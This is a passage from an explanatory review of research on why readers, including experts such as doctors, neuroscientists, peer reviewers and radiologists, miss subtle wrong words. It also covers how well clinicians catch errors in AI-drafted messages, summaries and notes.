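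Similar sounds can also make people miss a wrong word. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked what famous line Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. People missed the jazz musician as often as they missed Moses, and they missed names similar in both sound and meaning even more often. According to Büttner's table, people in one of these experiments detected 70% of names related in meaning, 51% of names related in both sound and meaning, and 91% of unrelated names. Büttner objects that "Armstrong" on its own is the right surname, so these errors involve more than a resemblance in sound. Drug names such as morphine sulfate and magnesium sulfate can also be similar in both sound and meaning.

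Whether readers notice a wrong word also depends on the rest of the sentence. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors after an accident. In one experiment, 26 to 46% of readers noticed that survivors shouldn't be buried when the accident was a plane crash, and 73 to 93% noticed when it was a bicycle crash, depending on the wording. Deaths and burials fit a plane crash so well that many readers didn't consider what "survivors" means. In another version, only 23% objected to burying "the surviving dead", a phrase that contradicts itself. Readers don't need to recall a Bible story to see that error, so the illusion isn't limited to half-remembered facts.

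### Focus

A sentence presents some information as its main point and the rest as background. "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" puts Moses in focus, whereas "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark" puts the number in focus. In an experiment by Brédart and Modolo with such sentences in French, readers missed 9% of the wrong names that were in focus and 34% of those that weren't, according to Büttner's table. Raposo and Marques suggest that readers take the background of a sentence for granted and so examine it less closely.

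Focus also affects how much detail readers remember. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004) showed people a short text twice and asked them to find any word that had changed. One text mentioned "the man with the hat", and the second time "hat" might be replaced by "cap" or "dog". Readers noticed the change to "cap" more often if an earlier sentence had raised the question of which man got into trouble, because the hat then helped answer it. They usually noticed "dog" with or without that sentence. Without focus, readers may remember only that the man wore something on his head, which is also true of a cap.

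These text-change experiments are relevant to model errors because the reader saw the correct word moments earlier, so partial knowledge of the subject can't explain a missed change. The task is also a little like reading a draft and then a model's edited version of it.

Focus doesn't always make a difference, though. In *Change detection*, people read pairs of sentences in which "flower" might become "plant", "rose" or "prince". Those who read both sentences in English noticed nearly all the changes, with or without focus, but focus did make a difference for bilingual readers who saw the first sentence in English and the second in French. Perhaps readers can keep the details of a single sentence in mind if they know a test is coming, but lose them when the task gets harder. Typography can also draw attention to a word. *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*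 reports that readers noticed more changes to words in italics.

### Better detection or more suspicion?

A reader can catch more errors by getting better at telling wrong words from right ones, which psychologists call higher sensitivity, or by objecting more readily to everything, which they call a shift in bias. The shift in bias also produces more false alarms. The models that rejected most of the false definitions of software terms, but also most of the correct ones, had a strong bias toward objecting.

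The experiment with "It was Moses who…" couldn't separate the two, because it had no matching sentences with the right name in focus. Kamas and colleagues therefore included correct questions in a series of experiments and counted how often people objected to them. The table compares each change with its baseline group or condition. A false alarm here is a "can't say" or "distorted" response to a correct question.

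| Change to the task | Wrong names caught | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying "NOAH took two animals" beforehand, instead of "Noah took TWO animals" | 75% against 63% | 4% against 3% | No reliable change |
| Only looking for wrong names, without answering | 62% against 40% | 11% against 5% | No reliable change |
| Printing the critical name in capitals | 66% against 53% | 6% against 4% | Higher |
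| First answering a question such as "What sea did Moses part?" | 59% against 47% | 3% against 4% | Higher |

The second row is the most surprising. People who could ignore the answer and concentrate on finding errors caught more of them, but mostly because they objected more readily. (The percentages are hard to compare directly because people in the baseline group could also say "don't know".) Even printing the wrong name in capitals helped only modestly. Across two experiments, people missed 25% of the wrong names printed in capitals and 34% of the others.

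Only the preliminary question about Moses improved sensitivity without a significant shift in bias. Kamas and colleagues suggest that this is because readers compare a word's features rather than the word as a whole. Suppose Moses has eight relevant features, six of which also fit Noah, and readers accept a name if at least 70% of what comes to mind about it fits the story. Moses scores 6/8 = 75%, so readers accept the name. Capitalizing it makes every feature twice as prominent, so the score is 12/16, still 75%. The preliminary question about the sea doubles the prominence of only the two features that distinguish Moses from Noah, so the score falls to 6/(6 + 4) = 60% and readers reject the name.

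The numbers are invented, but the argument suggests a practical difference between two ways of prompting a reader. Highlighting "average" in a report makes the reader look at the word, while asking whether a few very high salaries would change the figure makes the reader think about how an average differs from a median.

### Readers who half notice

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, found that some people who fall for the illusion notice something wrong and that some people avoid it without stopping to think, contrary to what the two-pass account implies. They asked 100 people 20 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong word. For each question, participants first had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left little capacity for careful thought. They then saw the question again and could take as long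 as they liked.

Participants caught 20% of the wrong words in the hurried first round and 36% in the second. Of the errors a participant eventually caught, they had caught an average of 46% in the first round. So careful inspection helped, but people often recognised the error without it. With a four-second limit and a harder pattern, first-round detection fell from 20% to 13%, and the share of eventually caught errors that were found in that round fell from 46% to 28%.

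People were also less confident when they missed an error. In the first round, their confidence averaged 72% when they fell for the illusion, compared with 90% when they correctly answered a normal question. Beucler and colleagues infer that the right name becomes active to some degree even in people who give the wrong answer. In their revised account, the question prompts two quick responses, "two" and something like "wasn't that Noah?", and the person gives the stronger one. If the two are close in strength, the person has doubts.

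A third experiment tested this with 200 people by varying how closely the wrong word was related to the right one. Goliath in place of Moses, for instance, was easier to spot. Detection rose from 14% with the closer words to 29% with the more distant ones under time pressure, and from 30% to 47% without it. If the revised account were right, people who missed the easier errors should also have had more doubts, but their confidence was 73% with the more distant words and 74% with the closer ones. The experiments therefore support the idea of a fast route to the right answer better than they support the details of the competition between responses.

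A faint doubt might be a useful reason for a reviewer to check a sentence again. But 72% is still high confidence in a wrong answer, and most people who missed an error the first time missed it again with unlimited time. The confidence question itself may have brought out a doubt that nobody would have acted on in ordinary reading.

### Text that is easy to read

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read. Song and Schwarz argue that readers take ease as a sign of familiarity and familiarity as a sign of truth. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to believe statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" when the print colour made the text easy to read. If ease also makes readers less critical, print that is harder to read should help them notice errors.

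Song and Schwarz gave 32 students the Moses question in either a clear black typeface or a grey script that was harder to read. With the clear print, 15 of 17 students (88%) answered "two". With the script, 8 of 15 (53%) did. In a second experiment, they asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua in the Bible story, although the story is about Jonah. The share who answered "whale" or "fish" fell from 47% to 23% when the print was harder to read.

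Each student also answered a normal question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. With the harder print, correct answers fell from 88% to 53% in the first experiment and from 63% to 50% in the second, though the second drop could be due to chance. The harder print seems to have made people doubt their first answer whether it was right or wrong, much like the shift in bias that Kamas and colleagues found.

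The evidence is also thin, since each student saw only one question with an error. If one more student in the script group had answered "two", the difference in the first experiment would no longer be significant by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. In the second, the rise in students who said that the question had no answer (from 23% to 40%) wasn't significant. Larger samples haven't supported a similar claim, that hard-to-read print improves reasoning. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined a well-known experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. That result is a reason not to rely on the typeface, although maths problems differ from Moses questions.

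Song and Schwarz also varied only the typeface, not the wording. Their theory predicts that readers will examine a language model's polished draft less closely than a clumsy human one, because clear sentences and familiar phrases should make a text feel easy to read too. That is plausible, but a typeface experiment can't establish it. Clumsy prose could also hide errors by using up the reader's attention.

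### Rare errors

Readers are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how many questions contained a wrong word. People caught a larger share of the wrong words when these were common, but still missed many.

Searches for objects in pictures show the same pattern. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained a tool, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

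The escape rate, the share of all images that contained a missed tool, was 3.5% (0.50 × 0.07) in the first case and 0.3% (0.01 × 0.30) in the second. Tools were 50 times rarer in the second case, but misses were only about 12 times rarer. If reviewers of text behave the same way, a model that makes fewer errors will still leave fewer in the reviewed text, but the reduction will be proportionally smaller than the reduction in errors made.

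Speckmann and Unkelbach, Kamas and colleagues, and Beucler and colleagues all put an error in half of their main test questions and warned participants that some questions would have no valid answer. A reviewer of model output may read dozens of correct passages before reaching a false one. The detection rates in these experiments could therefore be higher than a reviewer's, even before accounting for the length of the documents.

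### From trivia questions to long documents

Errors could be easier or harder to find in professional documents than in trivia questions. A reviewer may have the source text, more time and a professional duty to be careful. Expertise also reduces the illusion, according to research that Speckmann and Unkelbach cite. But a long document is tiring, and a reviewer may trust a machine's draft too much (automation bias).

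The effect of related meanings is the most likely to carry over to expert review, because experiments have found it with questions, statements and changed words, and in several languages. A subtle semantic error is also, almost by definition, close in meaning to the right word. But the experiments mostly used famous names and everyday nouns, not specialist terms, and none of the work described here measured how close in meaning "median" and "average" or "may" and "shall" are to specialists.

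The closest evidence on focus comes from an experiment by Baker and Wagner, listed by Büttner, in which readers had to underline false information in short explanatory paragraphs. In sentences with a main and a subordinate clause, they found 80% of the errors in the main clause and 69% of those in the subordinate one. Reports often put doses, dates and exceptions in subordinate clauses. In "The drug, which the trial tested for 26 weeks, lowered blood sugar", the number of weeks is background information, so an error in it may be harder to catch than a wrong result. But the paragraphs in the experiment were far shorter than a contract or a clinical file.

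Having the source text should help, since the reviewer can look up the right word instead of recalling it. The text-change experiments give only a rough idea of how much it helps, because their readers saw one version after the other and couldn't go back, whereas a reviewer with both texts open can compare them word by word. Comparing word by word works best for an edited document that keeps most of the original wording. A summary rewords the source, so most differences are harmless and the reviewer has to judge each one by its meaning.

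None of these experiments tested a wrong word repeated many times in a long document, but two findings suggest that repetition could make it harder to catch. Song and Schwarz list repeated exposure among the things that make material easier to process. Reading a wrong word even once can also affect what people later give as the right answer. Some minutes after their main test, Kamas and colleagues asked people questions such as who took the animals on the Ark. People gave the wrong name 14% of the time if they had seen it in the earlier question and about 3% of the time if they hadn't. Bottoms and colleagues found a similar effect and report that prior knowledge didn't protect against it. A model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones, so a wrong term on page 2 of a draft may well return on page 9, by which time the reviewer may have come to accept it.

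## How well do experts do when they are asked to look for errors?

Experts who know they are looking for errors still miss many of them, from about one in ten in short radiology reports to about seven in ten in medical research papers. Because finding or judging errors was the task in these studies, the results are roughly the best that experts can do with knowledge and attention alone.

An expert can miss an error because they don't know the right fact, or because they know it and don't apply it to the sentence in front of them. Roughly,

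detection rate = share of errors the reader knows enough to catch × share of those the reader does catch.

The Conversation describes an experiment that gives figures for both factors. Ordinary readers went through a story one sentence at a time and decided whether each sentence contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, although their knowledge should have let them catch at least 70%, so they used at most 43% of the relevant knowledge (0.30 ÷ 0.70). Even if expertise gave these readers all the relevant knowledge, they would still catch at most 43% of the errors unless it also led them to use a larger share of that knowledge.

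### Graduate students in and out of their field

In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields. Some contained a wrong word, and the students had to watch for errors while they answered. One history question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, though the forty-niners went to California for gold. A biology question, repeated in The Conversation, described water as having two helium atoms instead of two hydrogen atoms, and asked how many oxygen atoms it has.

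The students missed fewer of the wrong words in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. The biology students did better on biology and the history students did better on history, so differences in general ability or carefulness can't explain the result.

But expertise didn't remove the illusion, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the errors. Biology graduate students know what water is made of and are unlikely to skip an underlined word, so the most likely explanation is partial matching, in which "helium" fits the question well enough to be accepted. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes use such shortcuts to judge truth, and that people don't always retrieve a fact that is readily available in memory.

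Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) mentions a study in which Duke University undergraduates missed the error in 41% of questions that contained one, although they knew the right facts. In the first multiple-choice experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach, students answered "can't say" to 39% of the questions with a wrong word and to 11% of the sound ones. They must have missed some errors because they didn't know the right word, since other students from the same university could supply it for only 70% of the questions.

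These students all had to answer the questions as well as check them for errors. The doctors in the next experiment only had to check, like proofreaders.

### Doctors checking clinical notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing exactly one deliberately inserted error. Most are based on multiple-choice questions about patients from medical board exams. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the case description. The other 488 texts are real notes from three hospital systems in the Seattle area. Medical students introduced errors into half of these notes by replacing a medical term in each with a similar but distinct one.

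Many of the results are subtle semantic errors. In one note, a 23-year-old man suddenly loses consciousness while pitching in a baseball game, and his doctors diagnose aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The other findings point to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Both are heart conditions, and the sentence reads equally well with either.

Two doctors, both of whom caught that error, checked 569 of the team's 925 test notes. They judged whether each note contained an error and, if so, identified the sentence and corrected it. The first doctor classified 79.6% of the notes correctly and the second 71.6%.

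These figures look better than they are, because about half of the test notes (51%) contain an error. Someone who called every note wrong without reading any of them would be right about half the time, and so would someone who tossed a coin. Suppose a doctor knows the answer for a share k of the notes and tosses a coin for the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1.

By this formula, the first doctor knew the answer for 59% of the notes and the second for 43%. The formula gives a reasonable estimate of how much of the score comes from reading the note, although real doctors don't guess at random.

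Ben Abacha and colleagues also report how many of the faulty notes each doctor flagged, and for how many they identified the right sentence.

| Error in | Doctor 1: flagged the note | Doctor 1: right sentence | Doctor 2: flagged the note | Doctor 2: right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Next step in care | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Treatment | 72% | 68% | 73% | 70% |
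| Drug therapy | 80% | 72% | 82% | 76% |
| Organism behind the disease | 73% | 73% | 43% | 29% |

The last row is weak evidence because the whole test set has only 18 such errors. In the other rows, the doctors found the right sentence for 60 to 76% of the errors. Finding the sentence is a fairer measure of detection than flagging the note, because a doctor who flags a faulty note for the wrong reason will leave the error in place.

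For example, one note describes a woman with weakness, heartburn and a low blood count who had a test for blood in her stool. According to the answer key, she should have been referred for an endoscopy, an examination of the digestive tract with a camera. The first doctor instead flagged the lack of follow-up to an earlier cervical biopsy, and the second passed the note as correct. Arguably the key is as much at fault as the doctors, since a stool test is reasonable for such a patient. The right next step is often a matter of judgment, which may be why the first doctor flagged so many of these notes for something else.

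The published figures don't include a false-alarm rate, but they can be used to estimate one. If the notes the doctors reviewed had the same mix of errors as the full test set, the first doctor flagged about 81% of the faulty notes. With an overall accuracy of 79.6%, that doctor must have wrongly flagged about 22% of the correct notes. The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 28% for the second doctor.

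If 20 notes in 1,000 were faulty, the first doctor would object to more than 200 correct ones, and would presumably soon object less readily. The detection rates in the table therefore depend partly on the unusual mix of notes, as in the trivia experiment by Bottoms and colleagues.

The two doctors also had different strengths. The first doctor correctly identified the faulty sentence, or correctly passed a note with no error, in 77% of the notes made from exam questions and 42% of the hospital notes. The second doctor did so in 65% and 71%. Part of this difference may come from the notes, since it isn't clear that both doctors checked the same ones. Still, the first doctor's results alone would suggest that hospital notes are much harder to check than exam-based notes, while the second doctor's would suggest that they are slightly easier.

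The first doctor's difficulty with the hospital notes is surprising, because Ben Abacha and colleagues required every error to contradict at least two other parts of its note. In principle, a reader could find each one by comparing parts of the note, without recalling a rare fact. Perhaps the hospital notes are less tidy than exam questions, so real contradictions are harder to tell from ordinary clutter.

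Some of the misses in the exam-based notes must have happened because the doctors didn't know the answer, since board exams are meant to be hard. In one note, a four-year-old boy with repeated infections is diagnosed with common variable immunodeficiency. The right answer is Bruton agammaglobulinemia, an inherited immune disorder. The second doctor corrected this to X-linked agammaglobulinemia, another name for the same disease. The first doctor also objected, but suggested a related disease with a different pattern of inheritance. So a doctor can sense that a diagnosis is wrong without being sure of the right one.

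Experiments on the Moses illusion usually check whether people know the right fact by asking them for it separately. That would have been easy here, at least for the exam-based notes, because the original questions exist. Without this check, we can't tell how many of the missed errors the doctors would have recognised if asked directly.

### Neuroscientists choosing between two results

Expertise helps even less when the error concerns a new finding. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues describe BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of abstracts. Each pair contains a real abstract, published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, and a false version with the same background and methods but a different main result. Neuroscientists on the team wrote the false versions with as few edits as possible. For example,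 they replaced "decreases" with "increases" or swapped the roles of two brain regions, then repeated the change wherever needed to keep the abstract consistent.

The team then showed both versions to 171 other neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, and asked them to pick the real one. They were right 63.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so by the formula above they knew the answer in about 27% of cases. When only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on each abstract were counted, accuracy rose to 66.2%, which means they knew the answer in about 32% of cases.

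BrainBench is partly a test of prediction, so it doesn't show that neuroscientists miss most of the errors in their own field. A proofreader checks whether a sentence agrees with its source or with established knowledge. The participants had no source, and the result was too new to be established knowledge, so they had to work out what the experiment had probably found. If the real result was surprising, a well-informed expert had good reason to choose the false one.

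In another respect, the task was easier than proofreading, because participants knew that one of the two abstracts was false and could see where the two differed. A reviewer normally sees only one version.

The language models Luo and colleagues tested picked the real abstract over the altered one 81.4% of the time on average, but did much worse when given only the altered passages. The background and methods must therefore have contained clues to the likely result, which the human experts either didn't notice or hadn't read enough of the literature to interpret.

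The experts chose correctly more often when they were more confident, so a reviewer's doubt about a result is worth following up. But if a model summarises a new paper and consistently writes "increases" for "decreases", a specialist who reads only the summary has little chance of noticing. In MEDEC's hospital notes, by contrast, every false term had to conflict with something else in the note.

### Peer reviewers with the whole paper

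Peer reviewers can compare a paper's conclusions with its methods and tables, and they usually have days or weeks to do it. The medical journal *BMJ* tested how well its reviewers do this in an experiment that Schroter and colleagues published in 2008. The team took three published reports of randomised trials, removed everything that could identify the authors and asked 607 reviewers to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* adds that the altered papers contained nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each one.

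On average, the reviewers found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. This detection rate of 29 to 33% is less than half of what the two doctors achieved with the clinical notes.

Reviewers also varied a good deal in how many errors they found. If every reviewer had the same independent 29% chance of finding each of the nine errors, the number found would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 (√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71)). For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9. Some reviewers must therefore have been considerably more thorough or skilled than others, and an editor who sends out a single paper can't easily tell which kind has replied.

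There are at least three reasons not to apply these rates directly to subtle semantic errors:

- The seeded errors were major faults in a trial and its report, which are often larger than a single wrong word.
- The count includes only what the reviewers mentioned. Someone who finds two fatal flaws may recommend rejection and not bother to list the rest.
- Many reviewers know the disease better than they know trial methods, so ignorance may explain some of the misses.

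The first of these suggests that reviewers would do even worse at finding a single wrong word, which is usually harder to see than a badly designed trial. But the second suggests they notice more errors than they report. It isn't obvious which matters more.

Reviewers don't do better with flaws that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Most of these deficiencies are omissions, so there is no wrong word for the reader to notice. But the low rate makes it unlikely that the *BMJ* reviewers did badly only because the planted errors were artificial.

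### Radiologists checking short reports

Radiology reports are short and use a fairly small vocabulary, and radiologists do much better with them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues seeded 200 reports with common errors, namely omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while less senior specialists and doctors still in training caught 80.0%. The senior radiologists missed about half as many, a larger benefit from experience than BrainBench showed.

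The overall rates probably flatter both groups, because a spelling mistake is visible on the surface. Suppose a quarter of the seeded errors were spelling mistakes and everyone caught them all. The senior radiologists would then have caught 86% of the remaining errors and the others 73%. (The quarter is an invented figure, to show the size of the effect.)

Knowledge matters little for catching left-right errors, because every radiologist knows the difference. If a report mentions the left kidney in one paragraph and the right one in the next, a reader who misses the conflict has failed to compare the two. But no radiologist can find the error without the image if the report names the wrong side throughout. Readers may also have missed errors because they read quickly, as the fastest spent only 25 seconds on each report.

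As part of the work on *RadCLARE*, a program that looks for errors of meaning in radiology reports, two radiologists searched 1,000 finished hospital reports for natural errors. This produced a reference list of 506 errors, about one for every two reports. The radiologists often, but not always, found the same errors. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

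Suppose, for example, that each radiologist had marked 400 of the 1,000 reports as faulty. If they had chosen reports at random, they would have agreed on about 520. A kappa of 0.77 means that their agreement was 77% of the way from 520 to 1,000, or about 890 reports. Each would then have marked about 55 reports that the other had passed. If all these marks were correct, the two radiologists together would have found 455 faulty reports, and each would have missed 55 of them. Each would therefore have missed at least 12% of all the faulty reports, and more if there were some that both missed.

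Some of the disagreements will have been about what counts as an error. But when both radiologists had found the same error, they almost always put it in the same category, with an agreement of 0.94 on a similar scale, so they seem to have understood the errors in much the same way. At least some of the missed errors were therefore probably ones the radiologist would have recognised at once if a colleague had pointed them out.

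This is also the most natural interpretation of the graduate students' results. Expert readers know more facts to check a sentence against, and they are more likely to sense that a diagnosis or a number is odd. But they don't necessarily check each word against those facts, and a wrong word that fits well gives them little reason to.

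## How well do experts do when they check AI drafts as part of their work?

Professionals usually check AI drafts as part of a larger task, such as answering a patient or writing up a hospital stay. The share of errors they catch varies widely. Family doctors in a simulation missed about two thirds of the errors in drafted messages, while medical transcriptionists removed about nine in ten of the serious errors in dictated notes.

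### Family doctors answering patients

In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians dealt with 18 patient messages. A language model had drafted a reply to each message, and the physicians could edit it before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained an error. The table combines Biro and Ratwani's description of the errors with details from Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

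| Subject of the reply | What was wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| A medication | A typo in the drug's name | Spelling slip, usually visible on the surface |
| COVID-19 vaccination | Outdated advice | Subtle semantic error |
| Signs of a possible blood clot | The reply understated the urgency | Subtle semantic error |
| A child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis | General advice about stomach viruses, with no mention of the dangerous condition | Omission |

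The last error is the most serious. Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment, and it can look like a stomach bug. Only 5 of the 20 physicians flagged the omission. Biro and Ratwani suggest that once a draft offers a plausible diagnosis, a reader finds it harder to think of a less likely one.

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 missed each error, so the four miss rates can't have differed much. Even the typo went uncorrected about as often as the others, although some physicians may have noticed it and not bothered to fix it.

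Only one physician dealt with all four errors, but this adds little information beyond the average. If every physician had an independent one-in-three chance of catching each error, the chance of catching all four would be 1 in 81, and most groups of 20 would include no one who did.

Between 35 and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A record that a physician edited a draft is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

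Four of the 18 drafts contained an error, and the physicians missed such errors about two thirds of the time, so about 15% of the replies they sent contained an error (4/18 × 2/3). Ordinary drafts probably contain fewer dangerous errors. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that six radiation oncologists reviewed GPT-4's replies to questions from 100 invented cancer patients and judged that 7.1% of the replies could put the patient at risk if nobody edited them, most often because the reply didn't tell the patient to seek help at once. If doctors missed two thirds of such errors, about one message in 21 would still be risky. This is only a rough estimate, because GPT-4 is an old model.

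Biro and Ratwani's experiment also had no group of physicians who wrote their replies from scratch. Some physicians might have overlooked the ketoacidosis even without a draft, so we can't tell how many of the misses the draft caused. The experiment does show that the physicians trusted drafts they should have corrected. In the survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

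More careful editing would take time, and experts use AI drafts in large part to save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies can leave physicians with more editing to do.

### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

Lack of knowledge can hardly explain a missed error when the reader wrote the source text. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, to choose three of their own papers and write 12 questions about them. A language model answered the questions from passages in the papers. The participants then read the answers and commented aloud, first without guidance and then with a 34-question checklist of error types.

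Without the checklist, all ten scientists noticed that the model had misunderstood something in a paper, and eight noticed answers that were broadly right but had wrong details. But only one reported citation errors unprompted, compared with eight using the checklist (the study's text names only five of the eight). The scientists carefully compared numbers and technical claims with their papers, but only one set out to check the citations, so the checklist seems to have helped mainly by showing them where to look.

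The checklist didn't help with every kind of error. One scientist had reported invented or wrongly defined terms before seeing it, and nobody else reported any afterwards. The same was true of invented numbers. Perhaps few such errors were left to find, or perhaps the scientists kept missing them.

Wrong terms can be very hard for an outsider to spot. While the checklist was being developed, a specialist on the team asked about "BVI noise", which stands for blade-vortex interaction, the sound a rotor blade makes when it meets the swirling air left by another blade. The model expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", a real term from mathematics. It then explained the noise in terms of monopoles, when the relevant sources are dipoles, which radiate sound in a different pattern. The explanation was internally consistent, so a reader from another field would have had little evidence of an error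 except the mismatch between "Problem" and the I in BVI.

In another case, a scientist asked what a diffractive optic is. The model answered that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. All of these can happen to light, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction. The scientist caught the error without the checklist. "Diffusion" looks a lot like "diffraction" and belongs to the same subject, much as "Moses" belongs to the same book as "Noah".

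Specialist knowledge also helped with errors that involve no odd word. One answer about the testing of a microphone array left out the main test. The model's developer noted only that the answer lacked detail. The specialist recognised a mistake about the order of the tests, and pointed out that most of the lessons for improving the array had come from the omitted test.

The study has several limits:

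- The model, Mixtral-8x7B, was small and is now old. It made many errors, including answers that six of the ten scientists called entirely wrong, so its readers had good reason to be suspicious.
- Nobody listed all the errors in the answers, so one can't calculate a detection rate.
- The checklist always came second. Some of the improvement may come from taking a second look at the same answers.

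The improvement for citations probably didn't come from a second look alone, because a second look should have produced similar gains for other types of error. For most of those, the checklist raised the number of scientists who caught the error by two or fewer.

### Where review removed most of the errors

Reviewers do catch errors in ordinary working documents. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then, after an hour's break, by editing drafts from a language model. The drafts cut the median time per note from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

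An audit of the 50 drafts found one invented passage, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This is encouraging, but one passage and six readers are too few to establish a detection rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%. The physicians also had an unusual advantage because they had written up the same patient themselves shortly before.

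Removing one fabricated detail didn't raise the edited notes' overall correctness ratings. Three other emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 for correctness, without knowing which version was which. The unedited drafts scored 4.45, the edited ones 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The gap between the first two is tiny and the raters agreed only loosely, so I wouldn't conclude that editing makes notes less accurate.

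The largest improvement was in dictated notes. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes from two American health systems through three stages. Software transcribed a physician's dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with a careful transcript they had made from the recording. They classed an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care.

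| Version | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remaining errors by 49%. The physicians had the harder task, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors. Half of the notes also went unsigned for more than 23 hours, by which time a physician may not remember exactly what they dictated.

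Many of the software's mistakes were subtle semantic errors. It turned "Rapamune", a drug that prevents organ transplant rejection, into "Verapamil", a heart drug, and kept the dose of 4 mg. It also turned "the patient disagreed with this recommendation" into "the patient did agree with this recommendation". One error remained after both reviews. A physician had prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed, but the signed note left out "PRN", so it looked like a normal order for a regular dose.

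Errors involving clinical information, such as drugs and diagnoses, made up 15.8% of all errors in the software's text and 26.9% after the transcriptionists had finished. The transcriptionists must therefore have removed a larger share of the non-clinical errors than of the clinical ones, as one would expect if nonsense is easier to spot than a wrong drug.

Newer systems often do without the transcriptionist. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes "ambient" systems, which record the consultation and use a language model to turn the transcript into a draft note for the clinician to approve. This review of 57 studies cites the dictation results as evidence that human review makes a real difference, but those results depended mostly on the transcriptionist.

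AI transcripts can contain many errors for a clinician to catch. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, had Google's NotebookLM transcribe 12 practice consultations between medical students and actors. On average, a transcript contained 19 errors that changed the meaning, 8 of them involving medical terms. If a clinician removed half of the 19, as the physicians did at the last stage of dictation, nine or ten would remain. Fewer would reach the final note, since a note uses only part of the conversation.

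*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* reports that clinicians often change names, doses and descriptions of tests. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners that included 141 users of these tools, 44% of users said they find errors in 10 to 30% of their notes. Of the users, 41% said they correct nearly all their notes, and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. The doctors who correct little may have better software, or they may read less carefully. The survey can't show which, because doctors can't report errors they didn't notice.

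### Edited summaries that kept more inventions

AI text can be less accurate than human text even after both have been edited. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) used two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by the patient's own doctors and one by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Ten resident physicians edited the summaries without knowing their source. They had 10 minutes to read the patient's record and 3 minutes to improve each summary.

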